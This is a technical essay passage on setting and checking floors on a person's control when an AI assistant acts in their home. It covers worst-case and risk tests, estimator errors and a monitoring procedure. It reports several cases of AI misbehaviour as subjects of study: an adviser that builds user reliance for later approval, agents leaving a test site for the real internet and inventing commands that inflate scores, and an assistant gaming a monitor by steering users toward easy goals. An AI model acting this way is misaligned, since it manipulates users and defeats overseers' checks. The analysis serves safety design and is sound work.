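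Even with the right group and the right measure, the designer needs the full distribution of scores, not just the average and standard deviation. The Hungarian ICECAP-A scores had a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.13. A bell curve with those values would put a fifth of people above 1, the highest possible score, so the real distribution must have another shape. A tenth percentile calculated from the bell curve would probably be wrong. The designer also needs data from enough people. Among the eight wheelchair users, the tenth percentile is the count of the person who has least, and matching people more closely to the user leaves even fewer.

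### Large losses above the line

A population norm offers little protection to someone well above it. The wheelchair user could drop from 64 situations to 32 under the panel's standard, or to 12 under the tenth percentile, without the assistant breaking the rule.

Some defenders of sufficiency would accept this. Kinghorn and Afentou describe the view that improvements above the sufficient level have no value for society. In their further workshops with 69 people, the participants' representatives valued a year at the sufficient level at £33,500 and a year of full capability at between £33,500 and £36,150, or at most 8% more. But these were amounts of public money to spend on improving people's lives. Someone may reasonably decline to pay for other people's gains above the sufficient level and still object when a machine takes away her own capability above it.

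The better reply is to use the norm as a second floor alongside a fraction of the person's own level. If the fraction is 90% and the norm is the panel's 32 situations, the wheelchair user keeps the protection she had, and the norm is the higher floor only for people with fewer than about 36 situations.

### When everyone moves at once

A norm can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. In 2010–11 the median income in Britain fell by about 3% after inflation, which lowered the relative poverty line. The number of children below the line fell by 300,000, largely because the line had dropped. The British government also publishes a count that bases the line on an earlier year's median, adjusted only for prices, which avoids this effect.

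Assistants could cause the same kind of shift. Suppose everyone in the invented survey gets an assistant that must keep them at or above half the median, and the assistants reduce people's situations as far as that rule allows. Everyone who had more than 20 situations drops to 20, which becomes the new median. The threshold then falls to 10 after the next survey and to 5 after the following one. If the threshold is the tenth percentile instead, everyone above it drops to 12 and the threshold stays there, but nearly everyone then has as little as the most restricted people once had.

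The designer can prevent this drift by fixing the norm at a date before the assistants arrived, or by surveying only people who don't use one. A fixed number also goes out of date, however. Sen addressed a similar problem in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) by arguing that a standard can be absolute in what people are able to do and relative in what they need in order to do it. He took an example from Adam Smith, who noted that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen.

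The options an assistant's user needs for a given ability can also change. To manage her own money, she may once have needed to get to the bank. After the branch closes, she needs to be able to use a phone or a computer without the assistant's approval. A count of the rooms and doors within her reach would not change. A designer can keep the ability in the standard indefinitely, but has to review which options it depends on and raise the threshold when it requires more of them.

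## Worst-case guarantees

Besides setting the threshold, the designer has to decide in which cases the floor must hold. A worst-case floor must hold in every case in a stated set, so its strength depends on which cases the set includes. The set can contain the goals a person might have, the possible outcomes of chance events, the errors the model might contain, or the ways the assistant might fail. A floor that holds for one of these sets may not hold for another.

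### Any goal the person might have

Because an average over possible goals can hide a loss, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a reward that depends only on the goal that comes off worst. When the assistant finishes its task in state s′, it receives

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · min over V of V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the assistant's own task, α₁ and α₂ are weights, and each V measures how well a person could do at one possible goal. The minimum covers every V with a probability above zero, so a goal the person has a one-in-a-million chance of holding counts as much as one they hold every day.

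In their grid with the doll, the agent favoured whoever was furthest away when it used the minimum, and the majority when it used the average. This was a single layout, meant as an illustration, in which an agent lost one point per step and α₂ was ten times α₁.

Maximising the worst result is different from setting a minimum level for it. Suppose an assistant has to put a wheelchair user's phone down in a corridor, and she may want it 0, 1, 2 or 9 metres from one end.

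| Rule | Where the phone goes | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average | 2 m | 2.5 m | 7 m |
| Smallest longest distance | 4.5 m | 3.75 m | 4.5 m |
| Smallest average, with no distance over 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m |

The floor in the last row protects the far end of the corridor at a smaller cost to the other three places.

Taking the minimum across goals has two weaknesses. It compares scores directly, so a goal scored from 0 to 1 will usually determine the result when another is scored from 0 to 10. And if the list includes a goal that nobody could achieve, the minimum may stay at zero whatever the assistant does. The designer can solve the first problem by setting a separate threshold for each goal, and the second by leaving out goals that were already impossible.

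The extra reward arrives only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects a bad score may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and there is always some way to finish. A floor tested only at the end has a similar problem, because an assistant could block the garden door all afternoon and not break the rule until it finished the job.

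### Protection goal by goal

Klassen and colleagues call a plan goal-preserving if it minimizes the total weight of the listed goals it blocks. Each listed goal must have been achievable through the person's own actions before the assistant acted. If each goal's weight is the probability that someone will want it next, such a plan minimizes the chance that the next person's goal is blocked.

To find a goal-preserving plan, the planning program completes the assistant's task and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then tries to achieve each listed goal from that state, restoring the copy between attempts. Giving up on a goal adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is goal-preserving.

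The experiments covered ten distinct problems with 27 listed goals, plus two versions of one problem with extra objects. Across the ten problems, ordinary planning blocked six goals, planning to change as little as possible blocked four, and goal-preserving planning blocked one. But ordinary planning blocked nothing in seven of the ten, so only three could show a benefit from goal-preserving planning. Goal-preserving planning took 14 to 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

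In one problem where robots paint floor tiles, the plan that changed the environment least blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. As Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, no robot can stand on a painted tile, so even a small change can cut off another robot's route.

A goal-preserving plan doesn't guarantee that any particular goal stays achievable, because it only minimises a total. For example, the best plan for the truck that leaks oil still keeps the beaver from the wood. If all three of the animals' goals had to stay achievable, no plan for driving the truck to the factory would be allowed.

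The method also checks each goal from the same saved state, without considering sequences of goals. If the wheelchair user has enough battery charge to go to the shop or the park, but not both, each goal still passes. A designer who wants to protect her ability to make both trips has to list that as a separate goal.

### Four tests for chance events

These plans assume that each action has only one possible result. In a real home, the lift may break or a command may fail, so the same plan can leave a person with different amounts of control. For example, there might be two plans for the wheelchair user's house, with a threshold of 5 bits. Plan A always leaves her with 5 bits. Plan B leaves her with 6 bits with probability 0.95 and none otherwise.

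| Test | Condition | Plan A | Plan B | Does B pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average control is at least 5 bits | 5 bits | 5.7 bits | Yes |
| Chance constraint | Control is below 5 bits at most 5% of the time | 0% | 5% | Yes, just |
| Conditional value at risk | Average control in the worst tenth of cases is at least 5 bits | 5 bits | 3 bits | No |
| Worst case | Control is at least 5 bits in every possible case | 5 bits | 0 bits | No |

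A chance constraint limits how often a person's control may fall below the floor. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a stated worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth. Under Plan B, the person has no control in half of the worst tenth of cases and 6 bits in the other half, so the CVaR is 3 bits.

A designer who copies a CVaR setting should check which convention it uses. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), the setting runs from 0 for the plain average to 1 for the worst case, so 0.9 gives the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018), the setting is the size of the tail, so 0.1 gives the same average.

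The chance constraint ignores how bad a failure is. If Plan B left her 4 bits in the bad cases instead of none, its failure rate would still be 5%, but the average of its worst tenth would rise from 3 bits to 5, and it would pass the CVaR test. The CVaR test can be more lenient than the chance constraint. A plan that leaves her 4.9 bits 6% of the time and 6 bits otherwise breaks the chance constraint but passes the CVaR test, because its worst tenth averages more than 5.3 bits.

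The choice of unit can reverse the CVaR result. If we count situations instead of bits, the threshold is 32, and Plan B leaves her with either 64 situations or only the one she is in. The worst tenth of Plan B's outcomes then averages 32.5 situations, so the plan passes. Chance constraints and worst-case tests don't have this problem, because converting bits to situations never moves an outcome across the threshold.

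A designer can impose several tests together. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study plans that must meet conditions on the mean, a quantile (as in a chance constraint) and CVaR at once, and when such plans need to choose at random. Randomness can help even with our two plans. A rule that allows failures 3% of the time forbids Plan B on its own, but an assistant that picks Plan B with probability 0.6 and Plan A otherwise fails exactly 3% of the time and leaves her 5.42 bits on average. She may still reasonably object to losing all control because of the assistant's random choice.

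### A sliding scale between the mean and the worst case

Heitzig and Potham's measure of long-term power includes a parameter ρ (rho), which they call uncertainty aversion. Their axioms would also have allowed a plain average, but they chose the uncertainty-averse form because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty.

For one person at one moment, with their inequality parameters set to 1, an uncertain level of power I is worth as much as a certain level of

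−(1/ρ) · log₂ E[2^(−ρI)]

bits. Plan A is worth 5 bits at every ρ. Plan B is worth less as ρ rises.

| ρ | Certain level that Plan B is worth |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.7 bits |
| 0.5 | 5.1 bits |
| 1 | 3.9 bits |
| 2 | 2.2 bits |
| Very large | Close to 0 bits |

Plan B therefore fails a threshold of 5 bits once ρ is above about 0.57. The designer has one setting to adjust, ρ, but it is hard to explain to the person it protects. Few people could say whether they want a ρ of 0.5 or 1, but she can understand and dispute a limit such as "at most one bad day in twenty".

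### Planning for the worst luck

A worst-case floor over chance events needs no probabilities, only a list of what could happen. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) finds the lowest worst-case cost by working backwards, assuming that the worst possible next state follows every action. The same idea applies to control:

W(s) = min(M(s), max over a of min over s′ of W(s′))

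Here a is an action of the assistant, and s′ is any state that could follow it. W(s) is the highest level of the person's control that the assistant can guarantee from state s onwards, so the assistant can keep a worst-case floor of τ only if W(s) ≥ τ.

Suppose the wheelchair user is upstairs, the lift has a backup battery, and the assistant can either keep the battery charged or use it to run the washing machine. While the power is on, she has 64 situations either way. If it fails, she keeps all 64 with a charged battery but only 16 with an empty one. A worst-case floor of 32 therefore forbids running the washing machine from the battery, even if the power fails only once in ten years.

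Once a plan meets the required condition, improving its worst case further can make its average outcome worse. In one example from the same work, two actions achieve the best possible CVaR. An older method picks the one with the lower worst-case cost, although the other has a better average. The solution is to limit the bad outcomes and then choose the plan with the best average within that limit, much as a floor does.

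### Errors in the model

All of these tests rely on a model, which may give the wrong probabilities. A designer can state a set of possible errors and require the floor to hold for every model in that set:

M(s) ≥ τ under every model m in U

where U is the set. The neighbour who wants to leave his flat within ten minutes has a 98.7% chance of managing it if the lift works 99% of the time. He requires 98.3%. If the designer allows for a lift that works anywhere between 98.5% and 99.5% of the time, the lowest chance is 98.2%, and the floor fails. To meet it, the designer needs a more reliable lift, better evidence about this one, or a lower threshold.

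Assuming the worst value for every part of a model can be far too pessimistic, since the door, the lift and the chair are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) offers an alternative by proving that CVaR equals the average result under the worst errors within a fixed error budget. If the test uses the worst tenth of cases, the errors may make any outcome up to ten times as likely as the model predicts. Plan B's 5% failure rate could then be 50%, which lowers its average to 3 bits, the same figure as before.

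The designer can use this result to choose the size of the tail. Plan B's average stays at or above 5 bits as long as the true failure rate is at most one in six, about 3.3 times the modelled rate, so the plan passes a CVaR test that averages the worst 30% of cases or more. A designer who thinks the model could be wrong by a factor of ten should average the worst tenth.

Neither method covers an error that the model can't represent. If the model leaves out the caretaker who sometimes locks the lobby, no range of values for the lift will account for the locked lobby, and multiplying its probability by ten still gives zero.

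### Failure of the assistant

The discussion so far has assumed that the assistant works as intended. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan for its own failure, so that it has a reason not to let people depend on it too much. They describe two kinds of failure.

In one case, the robot may stop acting at any step, temporarily or permanently. The chance of this is set above 1 − γ per step, where γ is the robot's discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is more than 1% per step, so failure is likely within the period the robot weights most heavily.

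In the other, the robot may become permanently corrupted. The calculation then reverses the sign of human power in every corrupted state, so the robot predicts that its corrupted self would try to minimise that power. The calculation reverses the sign again when it evaluates the step from working to corrupted, so the robot, while still working, counts the damage as a loss. They also mention a robot that starts acting at random.

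The paper proposes this but reports no test of it. The sign reversal also requires ρ = 1, so a designer can't combine it with stronger uncertainty aversion.

A small assumed chance of failure may also have little effect on the score. Suppose the assistant could replace the wheelchair user's joystick and wall panel with voice control. If the assistant then failed, she could do nothing, whereas with the old controls she could still reach 16 situations, or 4 bits. With a 1% chance of failure, removing the controls lowers her average from 5.98 bits to 5.94. With ρ = 1, the score falls further, from 5.96 to 5.30, but a floor of 5 bits on either score would still permit the removal. The separate floor on what she can do with the assistant off does protect the controls.

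An assistant that acts against her is harder to guard against than one that stops working. It could lock her in a room away from the wall panel, which leaves her with 0 bits. If every inner door has a manual release, and the releases and the panel override the assistant, she keeps her 16 situations whatever the assistant does. This guarantee has to come from the hardware because the designer is assuming that the software has failed.

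### An adviser that might say anything

An assistant with no control over doors can still reduce a person's control if she follows its advice. Oberman measures her power by what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

Here π is her own plan, made without the advice, and σ is what the adviser says. V is the value she can expect for a given goal when a share ε of her actions follow the advice. If ε is 0, W is what she could attain alone.

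A kind adviser doesn't raise W, because the minimum includes bad advice that this adviser would never give. Oberman links this to the political idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is less free if someone could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. One objection is that a floor on W counts growing trust in a reliable adviser as a loss. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment counts actual help in the adviser's favor, but this doesn't change what the person can guarantee.

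The guarantee can shrink after the designer has checked it. In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard one, so with an adviser she can guarantee 1 − ε, where ε measures her reliance on the adviser. The adviser can send messages that increase her reliance, each raising ε by 1% of the gap between ε and 1. These messages earn the adviser slightly less approval now but more later.

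With Oberman's figures, if reliance never fades, an adviser starting at ε = 0 does best by sending 64 such messages, which raises ε to 47%. Her guaranteed value would meet a floor of 0.9 at launch but fall below it after 11 messages. Oberman proves more generally that a launch check that ignores how much weight the adviser gives to the future can't usefully limit the eventual loss.

An outside limit on ε bounds what she can lose from then on, but it doesn't undo changes the adviser has already steered her into. Regularly resetting the relationship can remove the adviser's reason to build reliance. In the example, building reliance leaves the adviser better off in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. These numbers come from a deliberately simple model, not from data about users.

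### When a guarantee forbids too much

Strict guarantees can rule out ordinary help. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could never make an omelette. Some agents in safe exploration research follow a similar rule and avoid any action that makes it too difficult to return to the start. Such a rule would prevent the wheelchair user's assistant from cooking her lunch, posting her letter or throwing away a broken chair.

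A strict guarantee may also be impossible to keep. Any lift can break, so a worst-case floor of 32 situations fails whenever the wheelchair user is upstairs, even if the assistant does everything right. People's options can also conflict. In another test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest route to an exit crossed one agent's garden. When the acting agent gave the garden owner's wishes a high weight, it built a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. No plan could have kept the short route open and the garden undisturbed.

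A guarantee can protect only a short list of options, which leaves the assistant free to remove others when its task requires it. A strict condition on a short list can also be simpler to set than a weight. In another test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent had to leave a key where five others might need it. With a weight of 1 on the others' access, the agent chose a room that two of them could enter. A weight of 5 raised this to four, and only a weight of 25 made the agent walk to the common area, which all five could use. Requiring that all five can get the key produces the same result without tuning a weight.

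The designer can also limit which errors and failures the guarantee covers. It might cover a broken lift, a power cut of up to four hours and an assistant that stops working, but not an earthquake. The person should know what is excluded, because their measured control or options could fall below the minimum in those cases.

The designer can also permit a small rate of failure, as the neighbour did when he accepted one failed trip a month, but must specify what the rate applies to. If Plan B carries an independent 5% risk each day, the wheelchair user has a 51% chance of at least one day without control in any two weeks. To keep her chance of having such a day in a year below 5%, the daily risk must be no more than about 0.014%.

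The rate should also apply to each home separately. A company with 10,000 customers could meet a 5% limit overall while the same 500 people had no control on any day of the year.

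## Checking a floor with imperfect measurements

The company can find those 500 people only by measuring their control, and each measurement is an estimate. If the wheelchair user has 4.5 bits and the estimate is 5.3, a check against a threshold of 5 bits fails to detect that she is below it. If she has 5.3 bits and the estimate is 4.5, the assistant refuses help it could have given, and she will probably notice and complain. A designer should therefore compare the threshold with a lower confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate that exceeds the true value only rarely, such as one time in twenty.

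When errors follow a bell curve, the check is

estimate − bias − 1.645 × standard error ≥ τ

The estimate must exceed the threshold by a margin equal to the bias plus 1.645 times the standard error, which gives 95% confidence. The bias is how far the method reads too high on average, and the standard error is the typical size of the remaining random error. If the bias is zero and the standard error is 0.3 bits, the margin is 0.49 bits, so an estimate of 5.4 fails a threshold of 5. The person's true control has to be 5.49 bits to pass half the checks and 5.99 bits to pass 95% of them. In practice, the threshold works like one of nearly 6 bits, and it rules out locking the front door even though that leaves her exactly 5. Four times as much data would halve the margin. Lowering the threshold would also make the check easier to pass, but it would still permit larger losses after the data improved.

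Rare failures take the most data to rule out. The neighbour wants to get out of his flat in time on at least 59 trips out of 60. To show this with 95% confidence, he would need 179 trips in a row without a failure, which would take three months at two trips a day. If his real success rate is the 98.7% that the model predicts, he has only a 10% chance of completing 179 trips without a failure. If the test allows some failures, he would need about 2,500 trips, or three and a half years, for an even chance of showing that he meets the floor. Testing the door and the lift separately, many times a day, is much quicker.

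### Estimators and their errors

A floor in bits requires an estimate of mutual information, or of empowerment, its maximum over all patterns of behaviour.

| Method | What it needs | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The probability of every result of every action | Low if it stops early; otherwise depends on the model |
| Counting | Many repeats of each action from the same state | High |
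| Variational bound | Pairs of actions and later states | Low in theory, either way in practice |
| Contrastive objective | The same pairs, in batches | Low, and never above log₂ of the batch size |
| Difference of contrastive scores | States, the person's actions and later states | Either way |

**Exact calculation.** In a small model, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also gives limits on its own error. In every round, the average score is a lower limit on the capacity, and the highest score of any action is an upper limit. For the door with three commands, these limits were 0.92 and 1.58 bits in the first round, and they met at 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm on their random states until the remaining error was at most a hundred-millionth of a nat. The main source of error is therefore the probabilities used in the calculation, which someone has to estimate.

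**Counting.** The obvious way to estimate them is to count how often each action led to each result. This reads too high, because chance coincidences in a small sample look like control. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the approximate bias, which in bits is

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2)

for r actions, s results and n observations. Suppose a panel has eight dead buttons and the chair wanders at random among eight rooms. After 200 presses, the buttons would seem to carry about 0.18 bits. With 64 commands that could each lead to any of 64 situations, it would take about 29,000 observations to bring the bias down to 0.1 bits.

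Subtracting the expected bias works only when the bias is small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared this correction with three others. When the same patterns recurred often in the data, the correction averaged 0.11 bits and hardly mattered. When they recurred less often, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed estimates below zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so this failure was obvious. The other three corrections failed without any such sign, which is worse for a floor.

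**Variational bounds.** These methods train a neural network T to score how well an action and a later state go together. For any T, the mutual information in nats is at least

(average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

A real pair is an action with the state that followed it, and a mismatched pair is an action with a state from another occasion. The inequality holds for exact averages but can fail for averages computed from a sample. A few rare mismatched pairs with very high scores may dominate the second average. If the sample misses them, that term comes out too small and the estimate too high, so this kind of "lower bound" is not a lower confidence bound.

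*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tested several such methods on problems where the true answer was known. One method began to overestimate when the mutual information was high, and all of them underestimated when the relationship between the variables was strongly nonlinear. A designer therefore can't count on knowing whether an estimate is too high or too low.

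Their remedy is to repeat the estimate on subsets of different sizes. If the estimate changes with subset size, it is biased, and the trend can be used to extrapolate. Their procedure also produces confidence intervals and identifies unreliable estimates. It gave reliable results for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples, but only when a few hidden variables produced the whole relationship.

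The contrastive objective trains a network to pick, from a batch of K later states, the one that really followed a given action. The resulting estimate can't exceed log₂ K, however much control the person has. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that this objective gives stable estimates that are much too low when the information is high and the batch is small. In the same conditions, an alternative without the cap was right on average, but its estimates varied widely.

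Estimates start to fall short when the true figure is still well below the cap. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula by which an estimate from a batch of 64 can reach at most 5.01 bits when the true figure is 6. The wheelchair user could therefore have her full 6 bits and measure barely above a floor of 5. This error is on the safe side, but it would make the assistant refuse a lot of harmless help.

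**The difference of contrastive scores.** *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates how much a person's action mattered by subtracting one trained network's score from another's. The first network scores later states given the action, and the second scores them without it. Training fixes each score only up to an unknown constant. This doesn't affect an assistant that maximises the estimate, because adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour scores best. But it can change whether a reading meets a floor. If the constant could be half a bit in either direction, a reading of 5.2 could stand for 4.7 or 5.7.

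Ryu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding batches that contain no real match, so the network has to learn absolute odds as well as which state is most likely. Other difficulties remain. The method needs a record of the person's actions, which can be hard to observe, and its tests used simulated people. It also measures effective empowerment, which can't exceed the control the person could exert. An accurate reading above the threshold therefore means that the control the person could exert is above it too, but a low reading may only mean that the person follows a fixed routine.

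### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) extended the difference method to text. The estimator first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. The paper measured the control of AI agents, but a designer could replace the agent's actions with a user's messages.

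In two text games with a known answer and varied wording, the estimator's typical error was 0.05 bits in one and 0.13 in the other, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting. These errors are small, but so were the quantities being measured. On one set of web-shopping tasks, three training runs of the estimator on the same agent's data gave 0.60, 0.58 and 0.48 bits. The agent would have passed a floor of 0.5 bits in two runs and failed it in the third, even though its control had not changed.

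Some errors were dangerous because they overstated control. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented commands that didn't exist, and the varied error messages they got back counted as control. In a web test, one model left the test site for the real internet in about 40% of its runs on one set of tasks, which raised its score. A confused user who lands on a different error page with every click could likewise appear to have plenty of control. Failed attempts to enter a password gave negative averages, which are at least visibly wrong.

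### How many bits a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distribution, the amount of mutual information anyone can certify grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, even with better networks.

Suppose N observations give N different results. The world might contain billions of possible results, but one with only 10N² equally likely results would also usually produce no repeats. A valid certificate has to allow for the smaller world, where the information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible results. A theorem for this case limits the certified information to 2 ln N + 5 nats, for certificates with 99% confidence and samples of at least 50. Even with 50 observations the limit is 18.5 bits, so this version of the theorem doesn't rule out certifying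 a threshold of 10 bits.

A stricter limit, log₂ N bits, applies to certificates based on the general comparison between two distributions that underlies variational and contrastive methods. Here the distributions are of real and mismatched pairs. Suppose one in N mismatched pairs were drawn from the distribution of real pairs. A sample of N mismatched pairs would include none of these at least a quarter of the time, so sampling could not rule them out. But if they exist, the two distributions differ by at most log₂ N bits. McAllester and Stratos prove this limit for a certifier who knows the distribution of real pairs perfectly and samples only the mismatched ones. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for a certifier who has to sample both.

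Under this limit, a 10-bit threshold needs at least 2^10 = 1,024 samples, a 5-bit threshold at least 32, and a 20-bit threshold at least about a million. A real estimator may need far more. The samples also have to start from comparable states, because a floor applies to her control in a particular state. If the designer can record only one suitable ten-minute period a day, collecting 1,024 of them takes nearly three years.

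Assumptions can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a home has 20 on-off switches and the designer knows that they work independently. Testing each switch 600 times without a misfire, half the time on and half off, would certify about 18 bits with 95% confidence. This takes 12,000 tests. Without that assumption, the log₂ N limit requires at least 270,000 samples to certify the same figure. But the certificate is valid only if the switches are independent, and an assistant that can rewire them can make them depend on each other.

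McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that avoids the limit by giving up any guarantee. It subtracts one estimated entropy from another, and because both estimates tend to be too high, the difference can be too high or too low. The estimator may be useful for research, but it can't be used to certify that a floor is met.

### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs no neural network. They divide the record of a person's interactions into windows of fixed length, with one pursued goal in each, and use two averages:

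- P is the share of windows in which the person achieves the goal she is pursuing.
- K is the average number of listed goals that a window satisfies, whether she intended them or not.

With N goals on the list, a window satisfies a randomly chosen goal with probability q = K/N. This is the success rate by chance. The certified amount, which they call the satisfaction floor, is

P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

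The formula gives a lower limit on goal revelation, the information that outcomes carry about which goal the person was pursuing. If outcomes were unrelated to her goal, they would satisfy it as often as they satisfy a random one. The formula converts the difference between those two rates into bits. Unlike the earlier limit based on goal-attainment power, this one allows goals to overlap.

With eight goals, the most the formula can certify is 3 bits.

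| Success rate P | Goals met per window K | Chance rate q | Certified bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 18.75% | 1.73 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 18.75% | 0.60 |
| 18.75% | 1.5 | 18.75% | 0 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 18.75% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 6 | 75% | 0.10 |

The last row is for a home where most goals come about whatever she does. She succeeds 90% of the time, but that is hardly better than chance, so we can infer little about her influence from it.

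The fourth row shows that the certificate measures how much is revealed about a person's goal, not whether she achieves it. Even if she never gets what she asks for, an observer can rule out every goal that the window satisfied. The formula gives the same 0.30 bits when she succeeds about 47% of the time. A designer can't tell these two homes apart from the bits alone, so the check must also require that P is higher than q.

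Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, so the result is also a lower bound on empowerment over the window. It could be used to test a floor set in bits, but only a low one, because a 10-bit floor would need a list of at least 1,024 goals.

The formula also assumes she is equally likely to pursue each goal. Real records will contain many trips to the kitchen and few to the attic, so the designer should calculate both figures separately for each goal she pursues and average them over the goals. A goal she never attempts provides no data, and only a deliberate test can show whether she could still achieve it.

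Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want the satisfaction floor used as a monitor, not as a training signal, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measurement makes that measurement unreliable. An assistant trained to raise P could talk the person into easy goals, or ask what she wanted only after seeing what happened. Either would raise P while her control stayed the same or fell. Repeatedly retraining an assistant until it passed would cause the same problem, so developers should keep the monitoring data out of training.

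### A checking procedure

The assistant still needs a model to check each action before taking it. The procedure below uses records to test whether that model can be trusted.

1. **Choose the goals and the window length.** Fix both before collecting data, because results from different lists or windows aren't comparable. A window should match the floor's horizon, which is ten minutes for the wheelchair user. If it is too short, slow successes count as failures. If it is too long, she may change her mind partway through, and more goals will come about by chance.

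2. **Label the windows.** She should name her goal at the start, on a device that the assistant doesn't control. A separate program can then check every listed goal against door, lift and location records. An attempt that she abandons counts as a failure. Her ratings of the assistant are no substitute, given what Sharma and colleagues found about user approval. Someone should also check a sample of labels by hand. If one in twenty recorded successes was really a failure, a success rate of 90% becomes 85.5%.

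3. **Set the sample size.** Use a lower confidence bound for P and an upper one for K, because a higher K reduces the certified amount. Suppose P is 90%, K is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The certified amount is then about 1.31 bits from 100 windows, 1.51 from 400 and 1.62 from 1,600. A threshold of 1.5 bits therefore needs about 400 windows, or 50 for each of eight goals. At ten a day, that takes 40 days. It takes longer if failures cluster, since a broken lift can spoil a whole day's windows and they then count as little more than one observation.

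4. **Apply the margin.** The floor passes if the certified amount is at least the threshold and the lower bound on P is above the upper bound on q. Set the date of the check in advance, because anyone who looks every day and stops at the first pass will pass too often. A failed check doesn't prove a breach, since the true figure may be higher than the certified one, but the assistant shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

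5. **Respond to a failure.** Return the assistant to the last settings that passed, tell the person, and test each option on the list directly. Switching the assistant off is a poor default for the wheelchair user, who would drop from 64 situations to 16. If the tests find a fault, repair it and collect new windows without changing the threshold. Essential options, such as the front door, need a faster rule. One unexplained failure there should bring a person to look at it the same day, without waiting for the other 399 windows.
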